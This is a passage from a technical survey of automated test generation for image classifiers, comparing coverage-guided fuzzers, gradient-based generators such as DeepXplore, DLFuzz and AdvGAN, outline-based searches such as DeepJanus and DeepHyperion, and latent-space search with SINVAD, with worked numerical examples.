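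DeepHunter's results are consistent with this concern. It found about 19,500 distinct reported failures across seven networks when guided by neuron coverage, and about 49,000 when guided by boundary coverage. On one network, neuron coverage soon stopped rising, so the program stopped keeping new batches and could only make single changes to old ones. It found no failures on that network. A criterion may therefore produce more failures simply because it lets more changes accumulate, regardless of what it measures.

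Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether sets of images with higher neuron coverage fooled the network more often, looked more natural and led to a more even spread of predicted classes. They produced 2,095 sets of 100 images by adding a term that rewarded more evenly spread neuron activity to two adversarial attacks and varying the settings. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with fooling the network in only 2 of 64 results, with naturalness in 1 of 64 and with evenness in 3 of 64. In one set of digits, raising coverage by about 40% led the classifier to label 45% of the images as 8, a class that activates many neurons anyway.

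This is strong evidence against maximising neuron coverage but weaker evidence against measuring it. An attack that must also spread neuron activity is less free to search for errors, so we would expect it to succeed somewhat less often. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that neuron coverage isn't useless, and warn mainly against making it the goal.

One argument for coverage guidance is that TensorFuzz found numerical errors that random search missed, although only in one small classifier with a planted weakness. A better argument for coverage-driven tools comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). It found them less effective than gradient-based attacks, but retraining on the attacks did not repair the defects that the tools had uncovered. This supports using the tools' transformations as well as gradient attacks, but it doesn't show that the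 coverage score was responsible for finding the defects.

Other researchers stopped relying on individual neurons. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and Bagherzadeh (2021) argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* that coverage may be a poor guide to faults when the inputs are natural, and they measure the diversity of the test images instead. Surprise coverage and class dispersion use the combined values in a late layer, so they do not require each neuron to have its own meaning.

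Some direct evidence supports class dispersion. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues made 129 faulty versions of three classifiers by introducing defects before training, and measured how well different test sets exposed the changes. Dispersion correlated with this score at 0.87, compared with about 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. But the test sets included fuzzed images that the original classifiers already got wrong. Such images tend to lie far from their class centre and near a boundary, where almost any change to the network can change the label. The correlation may therefore be weaker among sets of ordinary images.

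Dispersion also fails two of the three requirements that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) set for a coverage score in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. They argue that the score should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on their order and should have a known maximum. They were criticising Neural Coverage, a criterion based on how widely neuron outputs vary. Dispersion can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, if a class has one test image 10 units from the centre, adding another at 4 units lowers its dispersion from 10 to 7. Dispersion also has no maximum that would tell a tester when to stop.

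FuzzInsight's fuzzer avoids the falling score by keeping an altered image whenever it lies farther from its class centre than its parent did. This makes the criterion a search for unusual images, which may well be a good way to find errors. However, the score then measures how far the tests are from typical training images rather than how much of the classifier's behaviour they cover.

### What the failures reveal

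The individual failures are still valid despite the dispute over coverage. In one of FuzzInsight's examples, a house number is still plainly a 6 after a contrast adjustment, but the classifier labels it a 5, which shows that the classifier is too sensitive to contrast. Depending on the transformations a tool uses, such failures expose sensitivity to lighting, weather, geometry or sensor noise, and a developer can respond by adding such conditions to the training images.

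When an image has accumulated several changes, the cause of a failure is less obvious. A digit misclassified after a rotation, a blur and a drop in brightness may fail because of any one of them or only because of the combination. The tester can find out by applying each change to the seed separately.

FuzzInsight lists 923,289 reported failures for CIFAR-100, about 125 for each of the 7,400 available seeds, so many may come from the same fault. The mutated images also stay close to their seeds in content. Fog can hide part of a dog and rotation can tilt it, but neither can show the dog from behind or put it in a boat, so a classifier that fails on pictures of those kinds could pass all of these tests.

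## Computing pixel changes from the classifier's gradients

DeepHunter alters images at random and keeps the results that raise coverage. A program with access to the classifier's weights can instead calculate which pixel changes are most likely to cause an error.

### Gradient ascent on the image

A network's output depends on its weights and on the pixels it receives. A derivative measures how fast the output changes when one of these numbers changes, and a gradient is a list of such derivatives. In training, a program holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. A gradient-based test generator holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase a chosen quantity, the objective:

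new pixel = old pixel + s × derivative of the objective for that pixel

The step size s controls how far each pixel moves. Repeating the step is called gradient ascent, and it takes little time compared with training. *DeepXplore* reports that computing a prediction and a gradient for one photograph takes about 120 milliseconds on a classifier that took up to seven days to train.

### DeepXplore's objective

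DeepXplore needs at least two classifiers for the same task and a seed that they all assign to the same class, c. It picks one classifier at random and tries to make it disagree with the others by increasing this objective:

objective = sum of the other models' scores for c − λ1 × the chosen model's score for c + λ2 × the output of an inactive neuron

The first term keeps the other models predicting the original class, while the second pushes the chosen model away from it. The third activates a neuron that no test has activated yet, which raises neuron coverage. The weights λ1 and λ2 balance the three terms.

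Unrestricted gradient ascent would add a different amount to every pixel and produce something like noise. DeepXplore therefore offers three constraints that imitate conditions a camera might meet:

- **Lighting:** every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, and the average derivative determines the direction.
- **Occlusion:** only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change, as if something covered part of the lens.
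- **Blackout patches:** the program may darken several tiny squares but not brighten them, which imitates dirt on the lens.

Suppose models A and B both classify a seed as a 9, and the program picks B. Let λ1 be 1 and λ2 be 0.1, as in DeepXplore's image experiments, and let the inactive neuron's output be 0.2. If A's score for 9 is 0.80 and B's is 0.60, the objective is 0.80 − 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22.

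Now suppose that brightening the whole image by one level would raise A's score for 9 by 0.002 and B's by 0.016, and lower the neuron's output by 0.03. The objective would change by 0.002 − 0.016 − 0.003 = −0.017, so the program darkens the image instead. If these rates hold for ten levels, the scores become:

| | Score for 4 | Score for 7 | Score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, seed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
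| Model A, darker image | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Model B, seed | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Model B, darker image | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The objective has risen to 0.78 − 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.39. B now predicts a 4 while A still predicts a 9, so the program saves the image and moves on to another seed.

With only the lighting constraint and 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found 827 to 1,968 such images for each of three digit classifiers and at least 1,969 for each of three ImageNet classifiers. These counts are weak evidence of how the classifiers handle ordinary lighting, because the published algorithm doesn't limit how dark or bright an image may become.

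The benefit of the neuron term is also uncertain. In three runs on digits, raising λ2 from 0 to 1 reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% but increased what the paper calls diversity, the average distance between each new image and its seed. The images had therefore changed more, but they may not have differed more from one another.

The method also needs models that are different enough. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616 steps on average, and when they differed by 10,000, it needed 257.

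### DLFuzz needs only one model

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removes the need for a second model by comparing one classifier's predictions before and after the change. Its objective is:

objective = sum of the scores of the k runner-up classes − score of the original class + λ × sum of the outputs of m chosen neurons

The default settings are four runner-up classes and ten neurons. If model B were the only classifier and k were 2, the step above would raise the class part of the objective from −0.20 (0.30 + 0.10 − 0.60) to 0.12 (0.47 + 0.09 − 0.44).

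DLFuzz keeps an altered image for further changes if the image raises neuron coverage enough and is within a distance of 0.02 of the original. It reports a failure when the prediction changes. It doesn't require labelled seeds, which saves work, but if the classifier was wrong about the seed, the new prediction may be the correct one.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues tested both tools with 20 seeds per classifier. On one ImageNet classifier, DLFuzz produced 89 reported failures and DeepXplore 13. DLFuzz's changes were also 90% smaller on average. DLFuzz offers four ways of choosing neurons, including one that picks those activated most often and one that picks those activated least often. All four raised coverage by similar amounts, so the choice of neuron probably matters little for coverage.

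### DeepFault looks for suspicious neurons

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) chooses neurons that tend to be active when the classifier makes mistakes, whereas DeepXplore and DLFuzz choose neurons mainly to raise coverage. The idea comes from program debugging, where a line of code is considered suspicious if failing tests execute it often and passing tests rarely do.

DeepFault runs a labelled test set and counts four things for each neuron:

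- af: active, and the classifier was wrong
- nf: inactive, and the classifier was wrong
- as: active, and the classifier was right
- ns: inactive, and the classifier was right

It then applies a formula from debugging, such as Tarantula or Ochiai:

Tarantula = [af / (af + nf)] / [af / (af + nf) + as / (as + ns)]

Ochiai = af / √[(af + nf) × (af + as)]

Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 images wrong, and a neuron is active for 15 of the errors and 20 of the 80 correct answers. Tarantula scores the neuron 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, and Ochiai scores it 15 / √(20 × 35) ≈ 0.57. A second neuron is active for only two images, both errors. Tarantula gives it the maximum score of 1, but Ochiai gives it about 0.32 because the neuron was inactive for the other 18 errors. The formulas can therefore pick out different neurons. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*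 (2023) found that Tarantula often picks out different neurons from Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel, particularly in convolutional networks, while Ochiai and Barinel frequently agree.

DeepFault takes the highest-scoring neurons and computes the derivatives of their outputs with respect to each pixel. It averages these derivatives and uses the averages to change the pixels by at most 10% of the brightness range. The calculation does not use the predicted class, so it does not directly optimize for a wrong answer.

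The images still fooled small digit classifiers. When DeepFault excited ten suspicious neurons, accuracy on the altered images was between 13% and 40%, depending on the classifier and the formula. With ten random neurons, it was between 75% and 87%. Eniser and colleagues drew the random neurons from similar layers, so depth in the network does not explain the gap. On small colour photographs the results were mixed, and a third formula, D*, did no better than random choice.

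### SUNTest combines suspicious neurons with ordinary mutations

SUNTest, a later tool, also looks for suspicious neurons, but it changes the image with ordinary transformations such as rotation, blur and noise instead of gradients. Guo, Tao and colleagues argue in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (2025) that small gradients tend to produce nearly identical images. SUNTest favours images that strongly activate suspicious neurons and whose neuron outputs differ from those of failures already found.

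It also gives each neuron its own activation threshold, because an output that is high for one neuron may be normal for another. To set the threshold, the program divides the neuron's range of outputs on the training images into 1,000 intervals and averages the 100 most common ones. DeepFault uses one fixed threshold for all neurons.

Guo, Tao and colleagues count "fault types", which are pairs of a true label and an incorrect predicted label, such as a 3 classified as a 5. Ten classes allow 90 such pairs. A pair doesn't identify the cause of the error, so one underlying fault could produce several fault types.

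Across eight classifiers, SUNTest found on average 29.2 more fault types than DLFuzz, and 60.4 and 80.9 more than two other gradient-based tools, ADAPT and RobOT. More than half of the lead over DLFuzz comes from one classifier with 100 classes, and on another classifier DLFuzz found slightly more. SUNTest also makes larger changes than the other tools, including rotations, and its images were further from real ones on a standard measure of image features. But targeting the suspicious neurons does seem to help, since a version of SUNTest guided by randomly chosen neurons found significantly fewer failures on all eight classifiers.

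### AdvGAN learns to produce the changes

The gradient-based tools above must calculate a gradient for every new seed. AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trains a network G that takes an image x and outputs the pixel changes G(x) in one pass. Training minimises the loss

L = L_adv + α × L_GAN + β × L_hinge

where α and β are weights. Each part is an average over the training images:

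- L_adv = ℓ(x + G(x), t), the classifier's usual training loss computed as if a chosen wrong class t were correct. It is low when the classifier predicts t.
- L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))). D is the discriminator, which tries to raise this term, while G tries to lower it by making altered images look real.
- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), which penalises changes larger than c. If c is 2, a change of size 1.5 costs nothing and one of size 2.6 costs 0.6.

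The discriminator improves the images' appearance and can also help them fool the classifier. In one set of digit experiments, AdvGAN fooled the classifier 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% of the time without the discriminator's term, under the same limit on pixel changes.

The program needs the classifier's gradients only while it trains G. Afterwards it can produce 1,000 altered images in less than 0.01 seconds, whereas a common method that optimises each image separately takes more than three hours. If the gradients are unavailable even for training, Xiao and colleagues train a copy that imitates the classifier's outputs and use the copy's gradients. This worked much better when they kept updating the copy with the classifier's outputs for the altered images, which raised the success rate on one digit classifier from 30.7% to 93.4%.

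### Unlikely images with reliable labels

DLFuzz, DeepFault and AdvGAN are most open to the objection that finely tuned pixel changes test security more than ordinary function. Random camera noise of the same size would rarely match a pattern calculated from the classifier's weights, so finding many failures this way reveals little about how often the classifier will fail in use. Mzoughi and colleagues warn that many studies neglect how natural the images are, which limits the studies' practical value.

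The main reply is that small changes make the failures easier to trust, because the seed's label still applies if a person can't see the change. Guo, Jiang and colleagues inspected all 366 of DLFuzz's reported failures and found that every image still belonged to its original class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites a study in which people could not tell AdvGAN's images from real ones. Both checks came from the tools' own developers, so independent ratings would be better evidence.

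This reply is convincing about labels, but the images are still unlikely to occur. That may not matter to a security tester, because an attacker can produce them deliberately. A developer who wants to know how well a classifier will perform in bad weather should not rely on these tools alone.

The objection that computed pixel changes are unlikely to occur in practice has less force against DeepXplore, which simulates conditions that do occur, such as darkness and dirty lenses. But its changes are larger, which weakens the reply that the correct label stays the same. If DeepXplore darkens a digit until the strokes disappear, two models may disagree about an image that has no correct label.

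### Decision boundaries and the neurons behind errors

A true failure close to its seed shows that a decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, lies between the two images. In the example above, model B's margin between 9 and 4 was 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Each level of darkening lowered the score for 9 by 0.016 and raised the score for 4 by 0.017, so the boundary lay about 0.30 / 0.033 ≈ 9 levels away. Some other pattern of pixel changes might reach a boundary sooner, so this is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. Gradient ascent can also miss a nearby error, so a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists.

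A misplaced boundary can sometimes be traced to bad training data. In an experiment with DeepXplore, one digit classifier was trained on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. The program generated images that the first classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched for the training images most similar to them. This search found 95.6% of the mislabelled images. But a developer who suspects bad labels will rarely have a classifier trained on a clean copy of the same data.

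The evidence about individual neurons is weaker. A neuron that is often active during errors may contribute to them, or it may just respond to difficult images. Guo, Tao and colleagues tested this by reversing the weights of the most suspicious 10% of neurons in a late layer. On test sets containing between 20% and 100% adversarial images, error rates fell by 2.9 percentage points on average, which suggests that some of these neurons do contribute to errors. However, when 20% of the images were adversarial, the error rate rose for two of the eight classifiers, probably because the same neurons also help the classifier get other images right.

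## Searching over a hand-built model of the image

Generators that use a hand-built image model change a description of a handwritten digit, such as its outline, and then redraw the digit. Gradient-based generators mostly change pixels, so their images seldom look like a different way of writing the same digit. Most generators that use an image model ignore the classifier's gradients and instead try small random changes and keep the most promising results, usually with a genetic algorithm.

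### How a genetic algorithm searches

A genetic algorithm works on a population of candidate tests, for example 100 altered digits. In each round it runs the classifier on every candidate and assigns each one a fitness score, which measures how close the candidate is to causing an error. Selection then picks parents for the next round, favouring those with better scores. A common method is a tournament, which draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. Crossover combines parts of two parents into a new candidate, and mutation makes a small random change to it.

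DeepMetis and DeepHyperion, two of the tools described below, use mutation without crossover. This probably makes sense for digits, because joining half the outline of one 3 to half of another would rarely produce a legible 3.

The usual fitness score is the confidence margin. If a classifier gives a handwritten 3 a score of 0.90 for "3" and 0.07 for "8", the margin is 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83. A mutation that changes these scores to 0.85 and 0.11 lowers the margin to 0.74, so the search is more likely to keep it. If the scores reach 0.48 and 0.50, the margin is −0.02 and the program reports a failure.

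A search that only lowers the margin tends to keep finding similar inputs. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that evolutionary algorithms can concentrate their solutions in a small part of the input space. A tester could end up with hundreds of versions of one misclassified 3. The tools in this family therefore reward variety as well as errors, and they differ mainly in how they define variety.

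### From pixels to curves and back

The digit tools all use much the same image model. The tracing program Potrace turns the greyscale image into pure black and white, removes specks, and draws a smooth outline around the strokes. The outline consists of Bézier curves, each defined by a start point, an end point and control points that pull the curve towards them. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the digit 3 has 13 movable points, so 26 coordinates replace 784 pixel values.

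To mutate the digit, the program moves one of these points a short distance, which might flatten a curve or lengthen a tail. It then converts the outline back into a 28 × 28 greyscale image and gives that to the classifier.

The search changes only the digit's outline, so it cannot produce static or scattered noise. But enough small changes can still turn one digit into another, for example by closing the open side of a 3 to make an 8.

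### DeepJanus searches for pairs at the frontier

DeepJanus searches for pairs of nearly identical images, one of which the classifier labels correctly and the other incorrectly. In the example above, the failing 3 with a margin of −0.02 might pair with an earlier version whose scores were 0.50 and 0.47, a margin of 0.03, so the decision boundary must lie between the two. DeepJanus collects such pairs from different places along the boundary, and together they form the frontier of the classifier's behaviour.

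Every classifier has such a frontier, so finding one does not by itself indicate a fault, but a good classifier should have few or no frontier pairs among legible digits. If both images in a pair are clear 3s, the boundary cuts through images that the classifier should get right, whereas if both are scribbles halfway between a 3 and an 8, the boundary is about where a person would put it.

DeepJanus pursues several objectives at once using a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, which compares candidates by dominance. Suppose candidate A has a margin of 0.2 and lies 5 units from the nearest solution already found, while B has a margin of 0.3 and lies 4 units away. A dominates B because it is both closer to an error and more unusual. A third candidate with a margin of 0.5 and a distance of 9 is farther from an error than A but more unusual, so neither dominates the other and the algorithm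 can keep both.

DeepJanus's random mutations work, but slowly. When Chen and colleagues applied them to 1,977 digits that a classifier had labelled correctly, 15% had become reported failures after 200 rounds, 43% after 500 and 70% after 1,000. Complete runs also return few images. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, obtained about eight correctly labelled frontier digits from each run of around nine minutes. The small number matters less if the digits come from different parts of the frontier.

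### DeepHyperion fills a map of readable features

DeepJanus returns varied pairs but does not identify what they have in common. DeepHyperion sorts its images into a grid whose axes are features a person can name, such as stroke thickness and slant. It searches each cell for the image that comes closest to being misclassified.

The axes have to come from people. Zohdinasab and two colleagues first labelled a pilot set of 30 digits to agree on features, and then labelled 600 more. They rated each feature on a five-point scale and looked for a formula that matched their ratings:

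| Feature | How the program measures it | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Total distance between separate parts of the digit | 0.90 |
| Rotation | Slope of a line fitted through the digit's pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 0.05 |

Smoothness was dropped because the formula didn't measure it and the raters agreed on it only 66% of the time. Rotation passed, but its correlation was 0.43, so its cells only loosely match what people see.

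To place a digit in a cell, the program multiplies each feature value by a scaling factor and rounds the result down. The factor is the desired number of cells divided by the feature's expected range. For example, if digits have between 20 and 220 light pixels and the tester wants 25 cells, the factor is 25 / 200 = 0.125. A digit with 90 light pixels gets 90 × 0.125 = 11.25 and goes into column 11.

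The search uses MAP-Elites. The algorithm places an initial population on the map, then picks an image from an occupied cell, mutates it, and finds the cell where the new image belongs. If that cell is empty, the algorithm puts the new image there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two images has the lower margin. It therefore compares images only with others that share their features, so a thin 3 cannot displace a bold 3 even if the thin one has a lower margin.

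DeepHyperion-CS, the later version, favours parents whose offspring have recently filled new cells or improved old ones, whereas the original algorithm picks parents at random. It also changes the fitness function to give every failure the same value, −0.1, so the search doesn't spend time making narrow failures more extreme.

### Reading the cells

A map from one run shows whether the search found a failure in each cell, but not how common failures are there. Zohdinasab therefore combines several runs and calculates the share of generated images in each cell that the classifier got wrong. Suppose the combined map for one digit contains these reported failures:

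| | Slants left | Upright | Slants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin strokes | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 27 of 30 |
| Medium strokes | 2 of 20 | 0 of 25 | 3 of 3 |
| Bold strokes | 1 of 15 | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Failure rates are high across the whole top row, which suggests that thin strokes cause trouble at any slant. Bold digits fail only when they slant right, so neither boldness nor slant alone explains those errors. The cell where all three images failed looks worst, but three images are too few to support a conclusion.

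Zohdinasab's rule for a high-confidence cell takes this into account by requiring a failure rate above 0.8 and a confidence interval whose lower end is above 0.65. With a 95% interval, a cell with 18 failures in 20 images qualifies because its lower limit is 0.70, but a cell with three failures in three images does not, because its lower limit is 0.44. A cell in which every image fails needs at least eight images to qualify.

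In one real example from the thesis, a four-by-four map of boldness and discontinuity showed that the classifier failed on thin strokes and on bold strokes with moderate gaps. A developer could respond by collecting more digits written with a fine pen. Zohdinasab also reports that DeepHyperion-CS reached much more of the feature space than existing tools, whose failures came from a narrow region of it. The comparison somewhat favours DeepHyperion, since it was the only tool designed to fill that map.

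Once a map has shown a weak region, a tester can give its feature ranges to DeepAtash, another tool from the thesis, which searches for varied failures within them. Further training on the images it found improved the classifiers on the chosen features without making them worse elsewhere.

### DeepMetis looks for tests that expose damaged training

DeepMetis instead aims to generate images that distinguish a sound classifier from copies that developers have deliberately damaged, so that a test set containing these images will reveal mistakes in training. The damage imitates real mistakes, such as deleting 90% of the training images, mislabelling some images or stopping training after one pass through the data.

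Accuracy varies slightly from one training run to the next, so a small drop may be chance. Riccio and colleagues therefore train 20 undamaged and 20 damaged versions of the classifier. They count the damage as detected only if the difference in accuracy between the two groups on a test set is statistically significant and large enough.

The search starts from digits that the undamaged classifier labels correctly and uses two fitness scores. The first is the sum of the confidence margins on several damaged copies of the classifier, counting −1 for each copy that mislabels the image. If three of five copies are right, with margins of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two are wrong, the sum is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 − 2 = −0.9. The search tries to minimize this sum. It also tries to increase the second score, which is the distance to the nearest image in an archive of solutions.

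An image can enter the archive only if the sound classifier classifies it correctly and at least one damaged copy of that classifier misclassifies it. For each seed, the archive keeps only the image with the lowest first score. The program also repeatedly replaces images that the sound classifier misclassifies, and some of the weakest candidates, with new mutations of the seeds.

Riccio and colleagues applied this to 12 kinds of damage that a set of 4,813 digits had missed or detected only in severe forms. The detection score below averages over all 12, and 100% is the maximum:

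| Images added to the test set | Average number added | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% |
| From DeepJanus | 8 | 61% |
| From DLFuzz | 91 | 85% |
| From DeepMetis | 19 | 89% |

DeepMetis's lead over DLFuzz is small and was statistically significant for only two of the 12 kinds of damage. Its main advantage is that it needs about a fifth as many images, which matters because a person has to check each one. The images also revealed damage that the search had not targeted. When Riccio and colleagues withheld one damaged classifier at a time, images made for the others exposed its damage in 117 of 130 runs on digits.

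However, the starting score of 2% exaggerates the need for such a tool. The standard set of 10,000 test digits already detected all the damage, so Riccio and colleagues made room for improvement by removing the most informative digits, those on which the classifier was less than fully confident. The experiment shows that 19 well-chosen images can replace much of what the thousands of removed ones provided, which is most useful to a developer whose test set is weak to begin with.

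These images also reveal a different weakness from DeepJanus's. The classifier under test labels them correctly, so they show a gap in the test set rather than an error by the classifier.

### XMutant chooses the point and the direction

XMutant replaces DeepJanus's random moves with moves guided by a heat map of influential pixels. It assigns each pixel to one of the control points and calculates a weight for every point:

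weight = sum over its pixels of (heat / distance from the point)

Distances below 1 count as 1. If a point has two hot pixels, one with heat 0.8 at distance 2 and one with heat 0.6 at distance 1, its weight is 0.8/2 + 0.6/1 = 1.0. A point with a single pixel of heat 0.2 at distance 1 has a weight of 0.2, so the program is five times as likely to choose the first point. The program then moves the chosen point towards the centre of the heat around it.

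Chen and colleagues tested the two choices separately. The table gives the share of seeds that had become reported failures when the heat map came from a method called Grad-CAM++:

| Rounds | Random point and direction (DeepJanus) | Guided point, random direction | Guided point and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 21% | 74% |
| 500 | 43% | 54% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 77% | 99% |

Choosing the point helps a little, but most of the gain comes from choosing the direction. The lead shrinks over time because random moves eventually find errors on most seeds too.

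Not all of these failures are true failures, since human assessors gave only about 70% of XMutant's misclassified digits their original label. At that rate, the 97% at 500 rounds would fall to roughly 68% of seeds. Chen and colleagues also compared XMutant with DLFuzz, which alters pixels directly. XMutant produced reported failures from 74% of the seeds, compared with 60% for DLFuzz, and took about half as long per failure. Changing an outline can therefore be as efficient as changing pixels, provided that the search has guidance on where to change it.

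XMutant's heat map can show which part of an image influenced a prediction, but a person still has to identify the feature behind an error. In a misclassified 3, for example, the heat map might highlight the lower left, where the problem could be thickness, curvature or a gap.

### TopoMap finds regions without named axes

Defining features by hand takes time, and people may overlook the one that matters. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026), in *TOPOMAP*, try to find the regions automatically. Their program compresses each existing image into a shorter list of numbers, 86 for a digit, and groups images whose lists are similar. It does not generate new images.

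There are many ways to compress and group images, so the program tries several and trains a neural network to tell the resulting groups apart. It keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the pair of groups that is hardest to distinguish. For handwritten digits, this produced 90 groups, and the network was 94% accurate on the hardest pair. One group of 5s contained slanted digits with light strokes, another contained wide digits with thick strokes, and a third contained compact digits with thick strokes.

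People saw much the same differences in the digits. De Vita and colleagues showed participants examples from two groups and asked them to sort more images. Across pairs of digit groups, the correlation between human and network accuracy was 0.74. For small colour photographs it was only 0.35, just short of statistical significance. When asked how they had sorted the digits, 65% of participants mentioned boldness and 58% mentioned orientation. Both are close to features that Zohdinasab's team had chosen by hand as axes, which is some evidence that those choices were reasonable.

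The groups also helped locate images that expose damaged classifiers. On digits, the best groups held 2.5% of the test images on average and detected every kind of damage, while random sets of the same size detected the damage 42% of the time. This comparison favors TopoMap because De Vita and colleagues ranked the groups by how many revealing images they contained, and random selection did not use this information.

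The comparison with DeepHyperion is more informative but less conclusive. De Vita and colleagues sorted the same test digits with both maps and again picked the regions richest in images that expose damage. In the regions picked from TopoMap, 96% of the images exposed damage, compared with 88% for DeepHyperion. But these regions held only about three and five images on average, respectively, so the percentages are weak evidence. Separating misclassified digits from the rest is a more practical test, and TopoMap did this better for three classifiers and DeepHyperion for the other three.

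TopoMap thus seems about as good as the hand-made map at separating errors, and it saves the work of defining axes. But its groups have no names, so someone has to look through the images to find what a weak group has in common. This is easy for slanted 5s but harder for photographs, which TopoMap seems to group more by overall colour and background than by subject.

### The search needs a good image model

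DeepJanus, DeepHyperion, DeepMetis and XMutant can test a classifier only on images that their image model can describe. When Riccio and Tonella compared generators, they found no effective image model for ImageNet photographs, so they left DeepJanus out of that part of their study. A short list of control points can't capture all the texture, lighting, depth and other objects in a photograph of a pizza.

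Much simpler images can also cause problems. When Riccio and Tonella reused the digit outlines for photographs of house numbers, DeepJanus produced black-and-white contours without the original colours and backgrounds. Human assessors accepted only 61% of them as valid, compared with all of the handwritten digits it generated. A classifier may fail on such an image only because its training data contained no bare contours.

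Graphics software can sometimes supply the missing model. DeepMetis also tested a program that estimates where an eye is looking, using images from a 3D eye renderer. Testers could set only the head and eye angles, while the renderer set the lighting and skin texture automatically. For each mutation, DeepMetis therefore had to generate about 200 images and pick the one closest to the intended result. Where no renderer or drawing format exists, testers can apply the same kind of search to a generative model trained to produce the images.

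### What a weak cell reveals

If the image model is adequate, these methods can link errors to specific ranges of named features, such as strokes below a certain thickness or bold strokes with moderate gaps. This helps a developer more than a list of misclassified images because it suggests what training data to collect.

A weak cell does not prove that its features cause the errors. Thin digits might also tend to have small loops, and if loop size isn't one of the map's axes, errors caused by small loops will look like errors caused by thin strokes. A developer can check by thickening the strokes of misclassified digits from the thin row without changing anything else. If the classifier then gets them right, thickness was at least part of the problem.

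Because the search was designed to find errors, the failure rate among thin digits that people actually write may also be far lower than the rate on the map. To estimate the rate for handwritten digits, a developer would need to collect ordinary thin ones and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

Even named features do not always make an error understandable. Zohdinasab collected 48 questionnaires from people who compared feature maps with explanations that highlight pixels or words, for errors made by a digit classifier and a film-review classifier. The two kinds of explanation often gave different information about the same error, which is a reason to use both. In 28% of cases, participants found none of the explanations useful.

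## Searching the latent space of an autoencoder

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion need a hand-designed description of the image. An autoencoder learns this description from example images, so testers can run the same kind of search on images of clothing and house numbers, and on small photographs.

### Why latent vectors are easier to search than pixels

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) shows an autoencoder that uses six numbers to describe each image in an artificial collection of simple shapes, where each image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. Changing any one of the first five numbers changes one property of the shape: its horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation or type. The sixth has no visible effect. A program can therefore move an ellipse to the right by changing one number. If it edited pixels instead, it would have to change many of them together, and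 stopping halfway would leave a broken ellipse.

The features of real images are harder to separate. A computer generated the shapes from exactly five independent features, whereas a single latent number for a handwritten digit may affect its slant, width and thickness together.

For images of digits, the main advantage of searching the latent space is that most small moves in it lead to another digit-like image, while most small pixel changes only add noise. A smaller advantage is that the latent space has fewer dimensions to search. SINVAD, an early latent-space tool, uses 400 latent numbers for a digit of 784 pixels, or about half as many.

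The encoder of a variational autoencoder turns each training image into a small cloud of latent vectors, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from any vector in the cloud. Training also pushes the clouds towards a shared bell-shaped distribution, so they overlap and leave few gaps. A vector from a well-populated region is therefore close to vectors that the decoder has learned to turn into real images, and will probably decode to a plausible image. A vector from a sparsely populated region may decode to a blur, and one between two classes may decode to an ambiguous image, such as a shape halfway between a 7 and a 9.

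*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) compares searching over pixels with searching over the latent space. Both searches looked for digits with a chosen surprise score, which measures how unusual the classifier's internal values are. Changing pixels produced static or digits covered in noise, while changing latent numbers produced clean digits with the same score.

### How SINVAD searches

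*SINVAD* (2020) introduced the tool, and Kang and colleagues later tested it more extensively. For surprise scores it uses hill climbing, which adds a random amount to one latent number and keeps the change if the score moves closer to the target. To find images near a decision boundary, it uses a genetic algorithm with this fitness score, which it tries to minimise:

fitness = infinity, if the classifier still predicts the seed's class

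fitness = distance from the seed's latent vector, if the prediction has changed

The program encodes a test image as the seed and creates the first candidates by adding random vectors to it. In a 400-dimensional latent space, these candidates typically lie about 20 units from the seed. Suppose the seed is a 7. Candidate A lies 9 units away, but the classifier still labels it a 7, so its fitness is infinite, the worst possible value. The classifier labels candidates B and C as 9s, and they lie 18 and 13 units from the seed. C has the best fitness because it is closer, and the next generation will contain more vectors like it.

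SINVAD starts with candidates on the far side of the decision boundary and moves back toward the seed, whereas a search that lowers the confidence margin approaches the boundary from the seed's side. Besides using crossover and mutation, SINVAD resets some latent numbers to the seed's values, which removes changes that the new prediction didn't require and makes the search much faster. Its fitness score uses only the predicted class, so the method would work on a classifier that doesn't output confidence scores. If no candidate crossed the boundary, however, every fitness would be infinite and nothing would guide the search.

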